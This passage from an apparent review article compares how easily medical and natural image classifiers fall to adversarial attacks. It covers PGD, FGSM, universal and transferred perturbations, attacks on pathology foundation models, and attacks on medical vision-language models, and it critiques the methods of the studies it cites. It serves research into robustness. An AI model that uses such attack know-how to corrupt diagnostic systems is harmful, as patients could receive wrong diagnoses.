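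The CW attack avoids vanishing gradients because it works directly on the margin between class scores. On the three two-class tasks of Ma and colleagues, accuracies under PGD and CW differed by at most a quarter of a percentage point at 1/255, so vanishing gradients probably didn't distort those results. Konz and Mazurowski relied on FGSM, so their results can't be checked in the same way. They also trained each network until it fitted every training image, which tends to make the scores large.

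FGSM's weakness affects some kinds of image more than others, which changes their ranking. At 1/255, FGSM left the dermoscopy network of Ma and colleagues with between two and three times the accuracy of the ImageNet ResNet-50 that Benz and colleagues tested, and the retinal network with about a ninth of that ResNet-50's accuracy. Someone who ran only FGSM would conclude that skin lesion images are much harder to attack than everyday photographs and that retinal images are much easier. PGD left all three networks with 0.5% accuracy or less. The ranking of network designs can also change with the attack, as it did for ResNet-8 and ResNet-50 in the OCT tests by Rodriguez and colleagues.

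The broadest comparison of the two domains, by Konz and Mazurowski, uses FGSM, an attack that can change how datasets rank by vulnerability. If the loss curves more sharply around natural images, FGSM misses more adversarial examples there and exaggerates the extra vulnerability of medical images, while if it curves more sharply around scans, FGSM hides part of that difference. Repeating their experiment with PGD and a margin-based attack would settle the question and take little work.

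Even an iterative attack may be stronger on some kinds of scan than on others. *Stabilized Medical Image Attacks* argues that CT, retinal and endoscopic images differ so much that it is hard to produce perturbations that work consistently across them. It adds a term to the attack's loss that rewards similar predictions for the altered image and a smoothed copy of it, which is meant to help the search escape local optima. If a standard attack gets stuck more often on one type of scan, that type will look more robust than it is.

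### When every network fails

A strong attack with a large budget reduces all undefended networks to near-zero accuracy, which hides differences in their robustness. Finlayson and colleagues reported zero accuracy for three networks under white-box attack, but one of those networks could have needed ten times the perturbation of another.

Survival rates under such an attack are also imprecise because so few images survive. In the test by Ma and colleagues, two of the 467 dermoscopy images survived PGD at 1/255, so the true survival rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.5%.

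In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) attacked seven networks on four medical datasets with budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. Averaged over budgets and datasets, white-box FGSM succeeded 91.5% of the time and the iterative attacks at least 97.7%. For the vision transformers, the success rate had a correlation of only 0.01 with the L2 size of the perturbation. They conclude that success rate alone is an inadequate guide to robustness. That is reasonable, but their white-box attacks on transformers already succeeded at least 99.5% of the time on average, so a larger perturbation could barely raise the success rate.

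Curl and colleagues' figures are even harder to interpret because their networks used ImageNet weights without fine-tuning on the medical tasks. They counted an attack as successful if the network misclassified the altered image, but a network that has never learned a diagnosis gets most images wrong even without an attack. That may be why six quite different black-box attacks all scored between 80.5% and 81.4%. The study also included no natural images, so its high success rates are not evidence about whether medical images are easier to attack.

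A better measure is the smallest perturbation that fools the network on each image, which Konz and Mazurowski define as the robustness radius but didn't use for their comparison. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images whose radius is larger than ε, so the radii give the accuracy at every budget. They also show the perturbation size at which a typical image fails.

The budget needed to defeat every image depends only on the most resistant one, so it can be the same for two networks even if one is much easier to attack on most images. Suppose each network is tested on five images, with radii in units of 1/255 of 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 for the first network and 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 for the second. Both have 0% accuracy at 1/255 and need the same budget to defeat every image, but the median radius is 0.1 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The 99% threshold of Ma and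 colleagues has this weakness because the most resistant 1% of images determine it.

Published accuracies allow rough estimates of some medians, counting only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. Interpolating between the PGD results of Benz and colleagues gives a median of about 0.17/255 for an ImageNet ResNet-50. The median for the brain MRI network of Joel and colleagues was about 0.33/255, if they measured the budget on the original pixel scale. For the chest X-ray network of Ma and colleagues, the exact figures show only that the median is below 0.3/255, so a typical X-ray could be either easier or harder to attack than a typical ImageNet photograph.

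The measure still needs a strong attack, but it removes the choice of budget, which has done much to shape the conclusions so far.

### Attacks made on a different network

Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which the attacker has full access to the model, but someone attacking a hospital's model may have to develop the attack on a substitute network. Whether the attack then works on the hospital's model depends on both how similar the two networks are and how vulnerable the hospital's model is.

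In *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021) studied that likeness on three tasks: detecting diabetic retinopathy in 88,702 retinal photographs, labelling 14 conditions in 112,120 chest X-rays, and finding metastatic breast cancer in 327,680 small patches of lymph-node slides. They trained two network architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, and attacked them with FGSM and PGD. The attacker could not query the target. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so their main perturbation limit of 0.02 is about 2.5/255 on the usual 0-to-1 scale.

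They measured performance by AUC, where 0.5 is random guessing and 0 is a completely reversed ranking. The table averages over both attacks and both designs. "Pretrained" networks started from ImageNet weights, and the others started from random weights.

| Attacker's network compared with the target | Retinal | Chest X-ray | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, pretrained target | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
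| No attack, target with random start | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, both pretrained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same design, both with random start | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, only the target pretrained | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Different designs, both pretrained | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different designs, both with random start | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Same design, both with random start, different training images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
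| Different designs, both with random start, different training images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Shared ImageNet pretraining made the largest difference on retinal photographs. When the attacker's network and the target had the same design and were both pretrained, the attack cut the target's AUC from 0.94 to 0.00. When both started from random weights, the target's performance fell only to roughly chance. When only the target was pretrained, its AUC was still 0.80, so the pretrained retinal network was an easy target only if the attacker's network was pretrained too.

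Pretraining also made attacks transfer better between networks on X-rays, but the effect was smaller. On pathology slides, attacks transferred less well between pretrained networks of the same design than between randomly initialized ones. Bortsova and colleagues note that the effect was larger where pretraining helped more. ImageNet weights raised clean AUC by 0.08 on retinal photographs, by 0.03 on X-rays and not at all on pathology. They suggest that where pretraining helps, networks keep more of what they learned from ImageNet and so end up with similar decision boundaries. Identical starting weights can't be the whole cause, because retinal attacks also transferred better between pretrained networks of different designs.

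Training the attacker's network on a separate half of the collection also weakened the attack on every task, even though both halves came from the same source. Halving that set again weakened the attack further on retinal photographs, where the target's AUC rose from 0.56 to 0.75. Changing the network's design weakened the attack more than changing its training data on X-rays and pathology slides, and about as much on retinal photographs.

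Another experiment trained the targets on a tenth as many images as before. Attacks hardly affected the targets trained from random weights, although the retinal one had an AUC of only 0.61 before the attack. A pretrained retinal target's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13 when the attacker's network had the same design, even though the two networks were trained on different images. This weakness is realistic because ImageNet weights are so common in medicine, but it comes from how developers build the classifier.

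PGD is usually stronger than FGSM when the attacker has full access to the target, but that advantage didn't carry over to attacks made through a substitute network. At the main budget, with randomly initialized retinal networks trained on the same images, FGSM lowered the average AUC to 0.44 and PGD only to 0.56. An iterative attack like PGD can fit peculiarities of the substitute that the target doesn't share. Random damage explains little of the drop, because shuffling the same changes to different pixels left the AUC at 0.85.

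Bortsova and colleagues respond directly to Ma and colleagues. They write that perturbations in their black-box tests became visible before they were highly effective, so medical systems may not be very easy to attack in that setting. This conclusion fits their randomly initialized networks better than their pretrained ones, since one attack reduced a pretrained retinal network's AUC to 0.00 with a perturbation budget that they themselves describe as visually subtle. Finlayson and colleagues had also attacked pretrained retinal networks, using perturbations made on other networks of the same design, and reduced accuracy almost to zero.

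Their stronger objection is that the same budget can be more visible in one domain than another. It was almost invisible on retinal photographs and pathology slides, but already faintly visible on chest X-rays. If attacks in a domain need smaller numerical changes but those changes are easier to see, a lower ε doesn't necessarily mean the domain is easier to attack. The researchers judged visibility by their own inspection and a similarity score, and they recommend a blinded study with medical experts.

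### One pattern for every image

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, first showed that universal perturbations, which an attacker adds unchanged to any image, exist for ImageNet networks. They looked for a pattern v that is small but changes the network's answer k on most images:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P[k(x + v) ≠ k(x)] ≥ 1 − δ

"Universal adversarial perturbations" reports fooling rates of 77.8% to 93.7% across six networks on 50,000 validation images. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted class changes, whether or not the original prediction was right. The perturbations had an L∞ limit ξ of 10 on the 0–255 scale, or 4% of the largest pixel value in an average image.

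In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) used a similar method on seven network architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. The networks sorted skin lesions into seven classes and retinal OCT scans into four, and detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. Perturbations were limited to 4% of the average image norm for skin and X-rays and 6% for OCT. Under the L∞ norm, the skin and X-ray limits are almost the same as the ImageNet limit. The table gives L∞ fooling rates for architectures that are the same, or from the same family, in both studies.

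| Network | ImageNet, 10/255 | Skin lesions, 9.5/255 | Chest X-ray, 10/255 | Retinal OCT, 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 50.0% | 74.9% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 87.0% | 49.3% | 74.7% |
| ResNet (152 layers on ImageNet, 50 on medical images) | 84.0% | 87.9% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| GoogLeNet on ImageNet, Inception v3 on medical images | 78.9% | 90.0% | 79.8% | 73.9% |

The remaining three designs had fooling rates of 83% to 90% on skin, 71% to 77% on X-rays and 72% to 74% on OCT. Random patterns of the same size rarely changed more than 12% of answers, and usually far fewer. Medical networks are clearly vulnerable to universal perturbations, but only the skin networks had higher fooling rates than their ImageNet counterparts in every row, by 4 to 11 points. The OCT rates were lower than the ImageNet rates even though the OCT attacks had a 50% larger perturbation budget.

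The number of classes limits these rates. Universal patterns tend to push most images into one or a few classes, both on ImageNet and on scans. If a pattern forces every image in a balanced set of k classes into one class, it changes 1 − 1/k of an accurate network's answers. That is 50% for two classes, 75% for four and 99.9% for a thousand. The OCT results all lie just below 75%, and Hirano and colleagues found that the Inception network gave most attacked OCT scans the same diagnosis. The skin collection is unbalanced, so forcing every image into a rare class changes nearly all the answers.

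For the same reason, the 50% fooling rate for VGG networks on chest X-rays doesn't show that they are robust, although Hirano and colleagues describe them as relatively robust. A network that gives every patient the same diagnosis is useless. With half the L2 budget, one of their targeted patterns made VGG-16 classify 95.6% of X-rays as normal, and another made it classify 95.0% as pneumonia. Comparing fooling rates on two-class scans and thousand-class photographs therefore can't show which domain is easier to attack.

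Transfer between network designs shows a clearer difference, with X-rays and OCT scans harder to attack than natural images. On ImageNet, patterns made for one network changed 39% to 74% of another network's answers. Hirano and colleagues found that patterns made for Inception v3 changed about 45% of other networks' answers on skin lesions, but only about 10% on X-rays and 2% on OCT scans, which is close to the effect of random noise. The ImageNet figures are for L∞ attacks and the medical ones for L2, but this is unlikely to explain a drop from 39% to 2%. Hirano and colleagues suggest that the lower transfer may be due to fewer classes and greyscale images.

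Pretraining all the networks on ImageNet doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer between them. It helped when Bortsova and colleagues tailored a perturbation to each image, but it did little when the attack used a single pattern for all OCT scans.

Medical networks also weren't consistently harder to defend. After Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained an ImageNet network further on images containing universal patterns, a newly made pattern had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7%. Hirano and colleagues ran five rounds of the same kind of training, and the fooling rate fell from 92.2% to 82.1% on skin lesions, but from 70.2% to 13.1% on OCT.

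### Medical attacks made from everyday photographs

Hospitals can keep their scans private, so an attacker may not have the medical images needed to make a universal pattern. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto, 2022) tested whether public photographs could be used instead, on the medical networks from the earlier study. It replaced the medical images with 100,000 photographs from ImageNet or Open Images, another public collection.

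At 4% of the average image norm, patterns made from photographs changed about 80% of Inception v3's classifications on skin lesions and about 50% on chest X-rays. At 8%, they changed 40% to 60% on OCT scans. Patterns of the same size made from the medical images changed more classifications. The patterns made from photographs fell short on X-rays because the network classified about 80% of the photographs as pneumonia. The method therefore found a pattern that pushed images towards "normal", and healthy X-rays were already classified that way.

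Targeted patterns worked well in most cases, but some failed. A pattern made from ImageNet photographs led Inception v3 to label 97.1% of skin images as melanoma, the same rate as a pattern made from skin images. The equivalent pattern for VGG-16 reached 10.5%, barely above the 8.8% for random noise.

To see how much of this depends on pretraining, Minagi and colleagues also trained Inception v3 from random weights and doubled the attack budgets.

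| Source of the pattern | Skin lesions, 8% | Chest X-ray, 8% | Retinal OCT, 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical training images | 92.7% | 45.9% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet photographs | 50.0% | 22.2% | 75.3% |
| Random noise | 7.3% | 0.4% | 9.9% |

On skin lesions and X-rays, patterns made from photographs were much weaker than they had been against the pretrained networks, despite the larger budget. ImageNet pretraining therefore seems to make a medical network respond similarly to photographs and scans. On OCT, photographs and scans worked equally well, but the budget was about 40/255. Both rates are again at the level a four-class network reaches by giving every image the same label.

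*Fast Feature Fool* (2017), an ImageNet counterpart, made universal patterns without any training images by driving up the network's internal activations. These patterns changed 47.1% of VGG-16's answers on ImageNet and 56.4% of GoogLeNet's. Minagi and colleagues changed 30% to 50% of VGG-16's answers on skin lesions and about 50% on X-rays. The methods differ, but natural-image networks are evidently also fooled by patterns made without their own training data.

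Minagi and colleagues point out that their attack needs no medical images but does need the medical network's gradients, so it isn't fully black-box.

None of these black-box or data-free studies supports the claim that medical images are easier to attack than natural ones. Finlayson and colleagues, Paschali and colleagues, and Bortsova and colleagues did not attack any natural-image classifiers. Hirano and colleagues' universal patterns transferred no better between medical networks than the earlier patterns did between ImageNet networks, and they transferred far worse on two of the three tasks. Where black-box attacks on medical networks succeeded almost completely, as on retinal photographs, the attacker's network and the target shared ImageNet weights. A bird or car classifier fine-tuned from the same weights might be just as vulnerable.

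## Does the answer change with the dataset and the type of scan?

Medical images vary too much to share one level of robustness. Pictures of skin lesions appeared to be the hardest medical images to attack in one study and the easiest in another, although both used ResNet-50.

### Skin lesions at both ends of the ranking

Ma and colleagues found that FGSM at 1/255 reduced their dermoscopy network's accuracy to 29.98% and that of their retinal and X-ray networks to less than 2%. Rodriguez and colleagues reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on dermoscopy from 95.20% to 43.63% using PGD at only 0.1/255. Their table lists perturbation budgets 10 times as large for X-rays and 20 times as large for retinal OCT.

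The studies conflict less than they seem to. In the first, the dermoscopy network's advantage disappeared under PGD. Rodriguez and colleagues chose a different perturbation budget for each task, so their table doesn't compare the tasks directly, but their other results allow a rough comparison at 1/255. They report that adversarial training raised dermoscopy accuracy by more than 73 percentage points at that budget, which implies that the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy was below 2%. Its accuracy on X-rays was 0.83%, so neither task was clearly harder to attack.

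Their five-layer network, though, was easier to attack on skin lesions than on X-rays. At a budget of 1/255, it kept 88.37% accuracy on X-rays but at most about 56% on dermoscopy. That upper bound follows from two dermoscopy results: the weakest ResNet had less than 1.5% accuracy at 1/255, and the most and least robust networks were never more than about 54 points apart at any budget.

The two studies differed in much more than the attack.

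| | Ma and colleagues | Rodriguez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of skin images | ISIC archive | A set derived from HAM10000 |
| Skin task | Malignant or benign | Melanoma or anything else |
| X-ray task | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
| Starting weights | ImageNet | Random |
| Preparation | Cropped to 224 pixels | Resized to 224 pixels |
| Goal of the attack | Any wrong class | Least likely class |
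| ResNet-50 on skin images, no attack | 87.62% | 95.20% |

The goal of the attack can't explain the reversal, because the skin and X-ray tasks each had only one wrong answer. Pretraining could explain it only if it affected the two kinds of image differently. That is possible, since Bortsova and colleagues found that ImageNet weights mattered much more for retinal photographs than for X-rays, but they studied attacks made on a substitute network.

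The data are a more likely cause. HAM10000 has roughly 10,000 images, but Rodriguez and colleagues used about 17,800, so their set probably contains altered or repeated copies. They split it at random, which could put copies of one lesion in both the training and the test images. A network can then score well by recognising lesions it saw in training, though it may classify them by only a small margin. The X-ray task also changed, from collapsed lungs to pneumonia, and the X-ray network of Ma and colleagues had a low AUC.

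With only one dataset for each type of scan, a ranking of scan types only compares a few trained networks. To separate the effect of the scan type from the effects of the particular dataset and network, researchers would need several datasets of each type, all prepared and attacked in the same way.

Budathoki and Dhakal (2025) provide a third ranking in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation*. They fine-tuned CLIPSeg, a model that outlines whatever a text prompt names, on three datasets, then attacked it with FGSM and 40 steps of PGD. The Dice score measures how well the model's outline overlaps the correct one, where 100% is a perfect match.

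| Dice score | Heart ultrasound | Bowel endoscopy | Dermoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.87% | 88.83% | 92.27% |
| FGSM at 0.01 | 75.99% | 75.08% | 84.38% |
| PGD at 0.01 | 46.56% | 71.30% | 89.34% |
| FGSM at 0.1 | 71.05% | 58.36% | 75.84% |
| PGD at 0.1 | 15.16% | 47.78% | 83.24% |

Here the skin images were the most robust in every row. Budathoki and Dhakal conclude that greyscale scans are more vulnerable, and suggest that an attack on a colour image may leave one or two channels of a pixel intact. But FGSM and PGD can change every channel of every pixel at once. The greyscale ultrasound images also did no worse than the endoscopy images under FGSM, and did better at the larger budget.

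The PGD results also look unreliable. On dermoscopy, PGD did less damage than single-step FGSM, and on endoscopy the Dice score rose from 71.30% to 79.17% when the attack budget tripled. A well-tuned attack can't get weaker with a larger budget, because it can still use any change the smaller budget allowed.

### Retinal photographs, the untested case

Some of the most striking results in this literature come from retinal photographs, including the near-total success of attacks made on a substitute network. Konz and Mazurowski tested whether closeness between classes explains the gap in vulnerability between medical and natural images, but their seven medical datasets were all from radiology and included no retinal photographs.

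The omission matters because retinal photographs are in colour, like the skin photographs that Konz and Mazurowski tested separately. The skin photographs had label sharpness close to that of natural images. If retinal photographs also had low label sharpness, pixel distance between classes could not explain why their classifiers fail so easily. The classes might still be close in another sense, because Ma and colleagues set the boundary between two neighbouring grades of one disease, and a "mild" eye and a "moderate" one may differ by a few small spots.

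Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, attacked retinal classifiers built on a vision transformer. Their method changes an image in many small gradient steps, kept within the budget as in PGD, until its embedding (the network's internal description of it) matches that of an image with a different diagnosis. At a budget of 0.02, accuracy fell from 81.3% to between 5% and 6% on APTOS, a five-grade retinal dataset, and from 87.2% to about 27% on a two-class dataset. Raising the budget to 0.10 made almost no difference, so 0.02 was already more than the attack needed.

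Shams and colleagues also attacked another transformer, MedViT, on small images at a budget of 0.10. Accuracy was 17.8% on blood cells and 51.5% on skin lesions, but the higher figure is poor evidence that skin lesions resist attack. The researchers also report that 73.5% of the attacked skin images received the target's label. The two skin figures add up to 125%, which is impossible if every target had a different label from the original. Some targets probably had the same label, as random pairs often would in an unbalanced skin collection, and those images counted as correct even when the attack had worked.

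### Pathology slides

A pathology slide is too large for a network to process at once, so developers cut it into tiles and average the network's scores over them. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022), Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer to distinguish three subtypes of kidney cancer, using slides from 897 patients. They tested the networks on 249 patients from another hospital. They repeated the experiment on two subtypes of stomach cancer, with 191 patients for training. The table gives AUC under PGD, with budgets converted assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1.

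| Budget | Kidney, ResNet | Kidney, transformer | Stomach, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.960 | 0.958 | 0.782 |
| 0.06/255 | 0.919 | 0.944 | 0.380 |
| 0.19/255 | 0.749 | 0.908 | 0.029 |
| 0.38/255 | 0.429 | 0.827 | 0.000 |

The same network design failed much sooner on stomach cancer than on kidney cancer, although both tasks use the same kind of stained slide. The stomach network had less training data and a lower baseline AUC, and it had only two classes, which makes a complete reversal easier. Vulnerability can therefore vary widely between datasets, even within one type of scan.

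Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on 450 kidney tiles. At a budget of 0.38/255, it succeeded on 48.67% of tiles against the ResNet and 13.33% against the transformer. These rates seem to understate the damage, because they appear to count tiles that the network had already misclassified before the attack. At a budget of 0.1 (about 25/255), AutoAttack and the black-box attack Square both succeeded on 54.89% of tiles against the ResNet and 55.78% against the transformer. The two attacks would match like this if each had flipped every tile that the network first classified correctly, and no others. In that case, the ResNet would have been right on about 55% of tiles before the attack and would have lost 89% of its correct answers at 0.38/255, while the transformer would have lost 24%.

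By the same calculation, the ResNet lost 60% of its correct answers at 0.19/255, and interpolation gives a loss of about 70% at 0.26/255. In tests by Bai and colleagues, an ImageNet ResNet-50 lost 77% of its correct answers to AutoAttack at that budget. On this rough comparison, kidney slides are about as easy to attack as everyday photographs.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues conclude that vision transformers are inherently more robust and recommend them for pathology. To check whether size or extra pretraining explained the advantage, they also tested BiT, a ResNet with more parameters and more pretraining data, and found it even more fragile than the ordinary ResNet. This rules out a simple effect of either factor, but not other differences in training. Bai and colleagues compared closely matched networks on ImageNet and found them only about four points apart under attack.

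More recent work shows that the advantage has limits. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked seven foundation models, all of them vision transformers. Foundation models are large networks that learn from huge numbers of unlabelled images and then serve as the base for many tasks. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of each model to sort tiles of bowel tissue into nine types. They then made one fixed pattern, limited to 20/255, that pushes a model's embeddings away from their usual values, and added it to every tile.

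The pattern cut the accuracy of UNI2-h, the model used to make it, from 97.37% to 12.27%, close to the roughly 11% expected from guessing among nine classes. It also lowered the accuracy of models not used to make it, from 97.23% to 25.52% for Virchow2 and from 96.42% to 48.69% for Prov-GigaPath. On one collection of tissue images, it also harmed two convolutional networks. KimiaNet's accuracy fell from 92.75% to 46.89%, while CSCO started at 83.14% and kept only 20.01%.

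These results are consistent with the earlier ones, because 20/255 is about 50 times the largest budget in the pathology table, and Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' transformer also failed at 25/255. The retinal transformers failed at what is probably about 5/255. Transformers may well withstand tiny perturbations better than convolutional networks, but that isn't evidence that they resist larger ones that are still hard to see.

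The pathology models don't look weaker than natural-image models either. In the original work by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, universal patterns with half that budget, 10/255, changed 78% to 94% of ImageNet networks' answers. Vulnerability also varied between tissues on the same slides. Smooth muscle resisted the pattern best, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its dense and uniform texture. This slightly supports the idea that texture matters, although they didn't test it separately.

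### Which natural images?

Results for natural images vary even more. The brain MRI network of Joel and colleagues lost half its correct answers at a perturbation budget of about 0.33/255, if they measured budgets on the original pixel scale. Whether that seems fragile depends on which natural-image result it is compared with.

| Natural-image network | Budget that reverses about half its answers | Relative to brain MRI |
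|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG16 | More than 18/255 | More than 50 times as large |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | More than 2.6/255 | About 8 times as large |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | About 0.17/255 | About half as large |

Depending on the baseline dataset, the same MRI result can make scans look 50 times easier to attack than natural images, or twice as hard. MNIST is the least informative baseline because its digits are tiny, high in contrast and easy to tell apart. CIFAR-10 contains real photographs, but their small size accounts for much of the gap. ImageNet images match the input size of most medical networks, but the number of classes and the design of the network used here differ.

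Averaging several baselines doesn't solve the problem. Konz and Mazurowski's natural-image group consists of ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and two digit datasets, so half of the datasets aren't photographs of everyday objects. Resizing removes the difference in input size, but an enlarged digit is still a simple image. Separate results for each natural dataset would be more useful than a group average.

### Unbalanced classes and wrong labels

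Disease is rare in many medical collections, so robust accuracy can depend mostly on the healthy scans. Suppose a test set has 900 healthy scans and 100 diseased ones. Under attack, network A still classifies 720 healthy scans correctly but no diseased ones, while network B classifies 450 healthy and 50 diseased scans correctly. Robust accuracy is 72% for A and 50% for B. Balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, is 40% for A and 50% for B, so the ranking reverses. Most of the medical studies report plain accuracy, unlike the study by Mouton and colleagues.

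Imbalance might also make the network more vulnerable. Dong and colleagues argue that small, unbalanced medical datasets increase the risk of overfitting and of successful attacks. A network trained on few diseased scans could plausibly learn a poor boundary around them. Small, unbalanced datasets can't fully explain the medical gap, because Konz and Mazurowski still found a larger rise in loss on medical images when classes were balanced and training sets were the same size.

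The first effect of wrong labels is to limit the score a network can get. If 10% of test labels are wrong, a network that gives the true answer every time scores only 90%, and its robust accuracy can't be higher. The kidney slides are an extreme case, because Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues gave every tile the label of its whole slide without anyone marking the tumour, so a tile of healthy tissue could be labelled as cancer. That may be why the network seems to have been right on only about 55% of tiles. With so few tiles right to begin with, an attack success rate of 49% could mean that the network lost almost nine in ten of its correct answers.

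Label errors also affect training. If one scan in a cluster of similar healthy scans is labelled "diseased" by mistake, a network that fits every training label has to bend its decision boundary around that scan. A small change is then enough to make the network misclassify the healthy scans nearby. Konz and Mazurowski trained their networks until the networks fitted all the training images, so any mislabelled scans could have had this effect.

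Specialists often disagree about medical images, so the labels are probably less certain than the label "ship" on a photograph. This label noise could contribute to the gap in vulnerability between medical and natural images. To measure its contribution, researchers could change a known share of labels in a medical and a natural dataset, retrain the networks and see how much smaller the perturbations needed to fool them become.

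### Foundation models and vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. These models allow a new kind of control, because a general-purpose model and a medical one can answer the same questions about the same scans.

*When Background Matters* (2026) describes MedFocusLeak, an attack that also works on closed models, whose gradients the attacker can't access. The paper scores the attack's success on medical images from 0 to 1 for each model and compares it with earlier attacks.

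| Model | Type | Best earlier attack | MedFocusLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL | General-purpose | 0.523 | 0.672 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | General-purpose, reasoning | 0.274 | 0.408 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical, reasoning | 0.277 | 0.340 |

The medical model was not the easiest to attack. It resisted both attacks better than InternVL, matched Gemini under the earlier attack, and did better than Gemini under the new one. *When Background Matters* attributes the lower scores to reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Comparing three models isn't enough to separate the effect of reasoning from that of medical training, and the success of a transferred attack also depends on how closely the target model resembles the models the attacker used.

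*SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports another benefit from reasoning, but only in models trained to resist attack. Ordinary fine-tuned vision-language models answered medical questions with high accuracy, but their accuracy fell to about 25% or 26% under PGD. The accuracy of an adversarially fine-tuned model that reasons before answering fell only from 91.47% to 84.45%. Failure under attack is therefore not inevitable for vision-language models on medical content, as earlier researchers found with smaller classifiers that they trained adversarially.

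Attacks on the image can also cause wrong answers about a whole slide. Wang and colleagues added a fixed pattern to the tiles that SlideChat, a pathology assistant, uses to answer questions, and its accuracy on one hormone-receptor test fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. Its accuracy across all tasks fell much less, from 54.2% to 49.1%, although SlideChat was not very accurate to begin with.

In *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025) used PGD to create adversarial images against MedGemma, Google's medical model, then tried those images on other medical models and on proprietary ones. They covered CT, MRI, ultrasound, pathology, endoscopy and skin images, but three cases of each are too few to rank the types of scan.

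Including a general-purpose model in these experiments helps to show whether medical training makes a model fragile. But all the experiments use medical images, so they can't show whether scans are easier to attack than photographs. To test that, researchers could ask one general-purpose model equally difficult multiple-choice questions about both and find the smallest perturbation that changes each answer.

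### Random damage and deliberate attacks

Many recent benchmarks test medical models on blur, noise and other corruptions instead of attacks. Both kinds of test measure "robustness", but they can give completely different results. Wang and colleagues found that random noise had a negligible effect on all seven models at a limit of 20/255, the same limit at which their attack pattern reduced UNI2-h to 12.27%.

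Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, measure the chance that a random change leaves the answer correct:

R(x, γ) = P[f(x + δ) = y], for random δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ γ

Here γ limits the size of the change and f gives the network's answer. If one change in a million fools the network on some image, that image scores 99.9999% on this measure but counts as a failure under the best possible attack.

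Zhang and colleagues tested two ResNets on PathMNIST, a set of bowel-tissue images in nine classes. ResNet-18 classified 90.68% of clean images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 66.03% for defocus and 40.20% for motion blur. ResNet-50 scored higher for defocus, at 72.32%, but about the same for motion blur, at 40.74%. The study did not include any attacks, so these figures don't show how small a deliberate change could fool the networks.

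Mouton and colleagues tested both kinds of failure on the same PathMNIST networks, so their results are the better comparison. The table shows balanced accuracy, and the figure for corruptions is an average over a standard set called MedMNIST-C.

| Network | Clean | Random corruptions | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% | At most 0.04% |
| Adversarially trained | 76.08% | 45.78% | 57.45% |

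The attack hurt the ordinary network far more than corruption did, even though corruptions can alter an image much more visibly. Corruption hurt the adversarially trained network more than the attack did. That network had been trained to withstand any change of up to 4/255 per pixel value, but blur or a change in contrast can go well beyond that. A good score on one test therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

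General-purpose models can also serve as controls in corruption tests. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied 40 kinds of corruption, including scanner-specific artefacts, to eight types of medical image, with each corruption set to five levels of visible damage. On questions about the images, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy before corruption, 67.0%, but lost 36.1 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, also general-purpose, started at 50.0% and lost about 6 points, while MedGemma, a medical model, lost 3.1.

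The two general-purpose models differ so much that medical training can't be the only reason for MedGemma's stability. A less accurate model also has less accuracy to lose. Gemini's 36.1-point loss is hard to reconcile with the benchmark's finding that even the most harmful corruptions on this task, two kinds of blur, lower accuracy by only about 8 points. If that figure is an average over the five models, Gemini's loss alone would account for most of it.

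The type of scan also mattered when Cui and colleagues tested models that outline organs and lesions. Overlap with the correct outline, measured from 0 to 1, fell by 0.019 on brain MRI and 0.050 on bowel endoscopy. The method of fine-tuning made a similar difference. The average drop was 0.025 for models fine-tuned by updating all the weights and 0.048 for those fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

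Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, also found that corrupted images severely reduced performance across five medical models and five types of scan. But they report that low-rank adaptation (LoRA), combined with a few training examples, improved robustness. The two results concern different models and tasks, so the effect of fine-tuning on robustness, like the effect of scan type, probably doesn't follow a single rule.

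## Are attacks on medical images also easier to detect?

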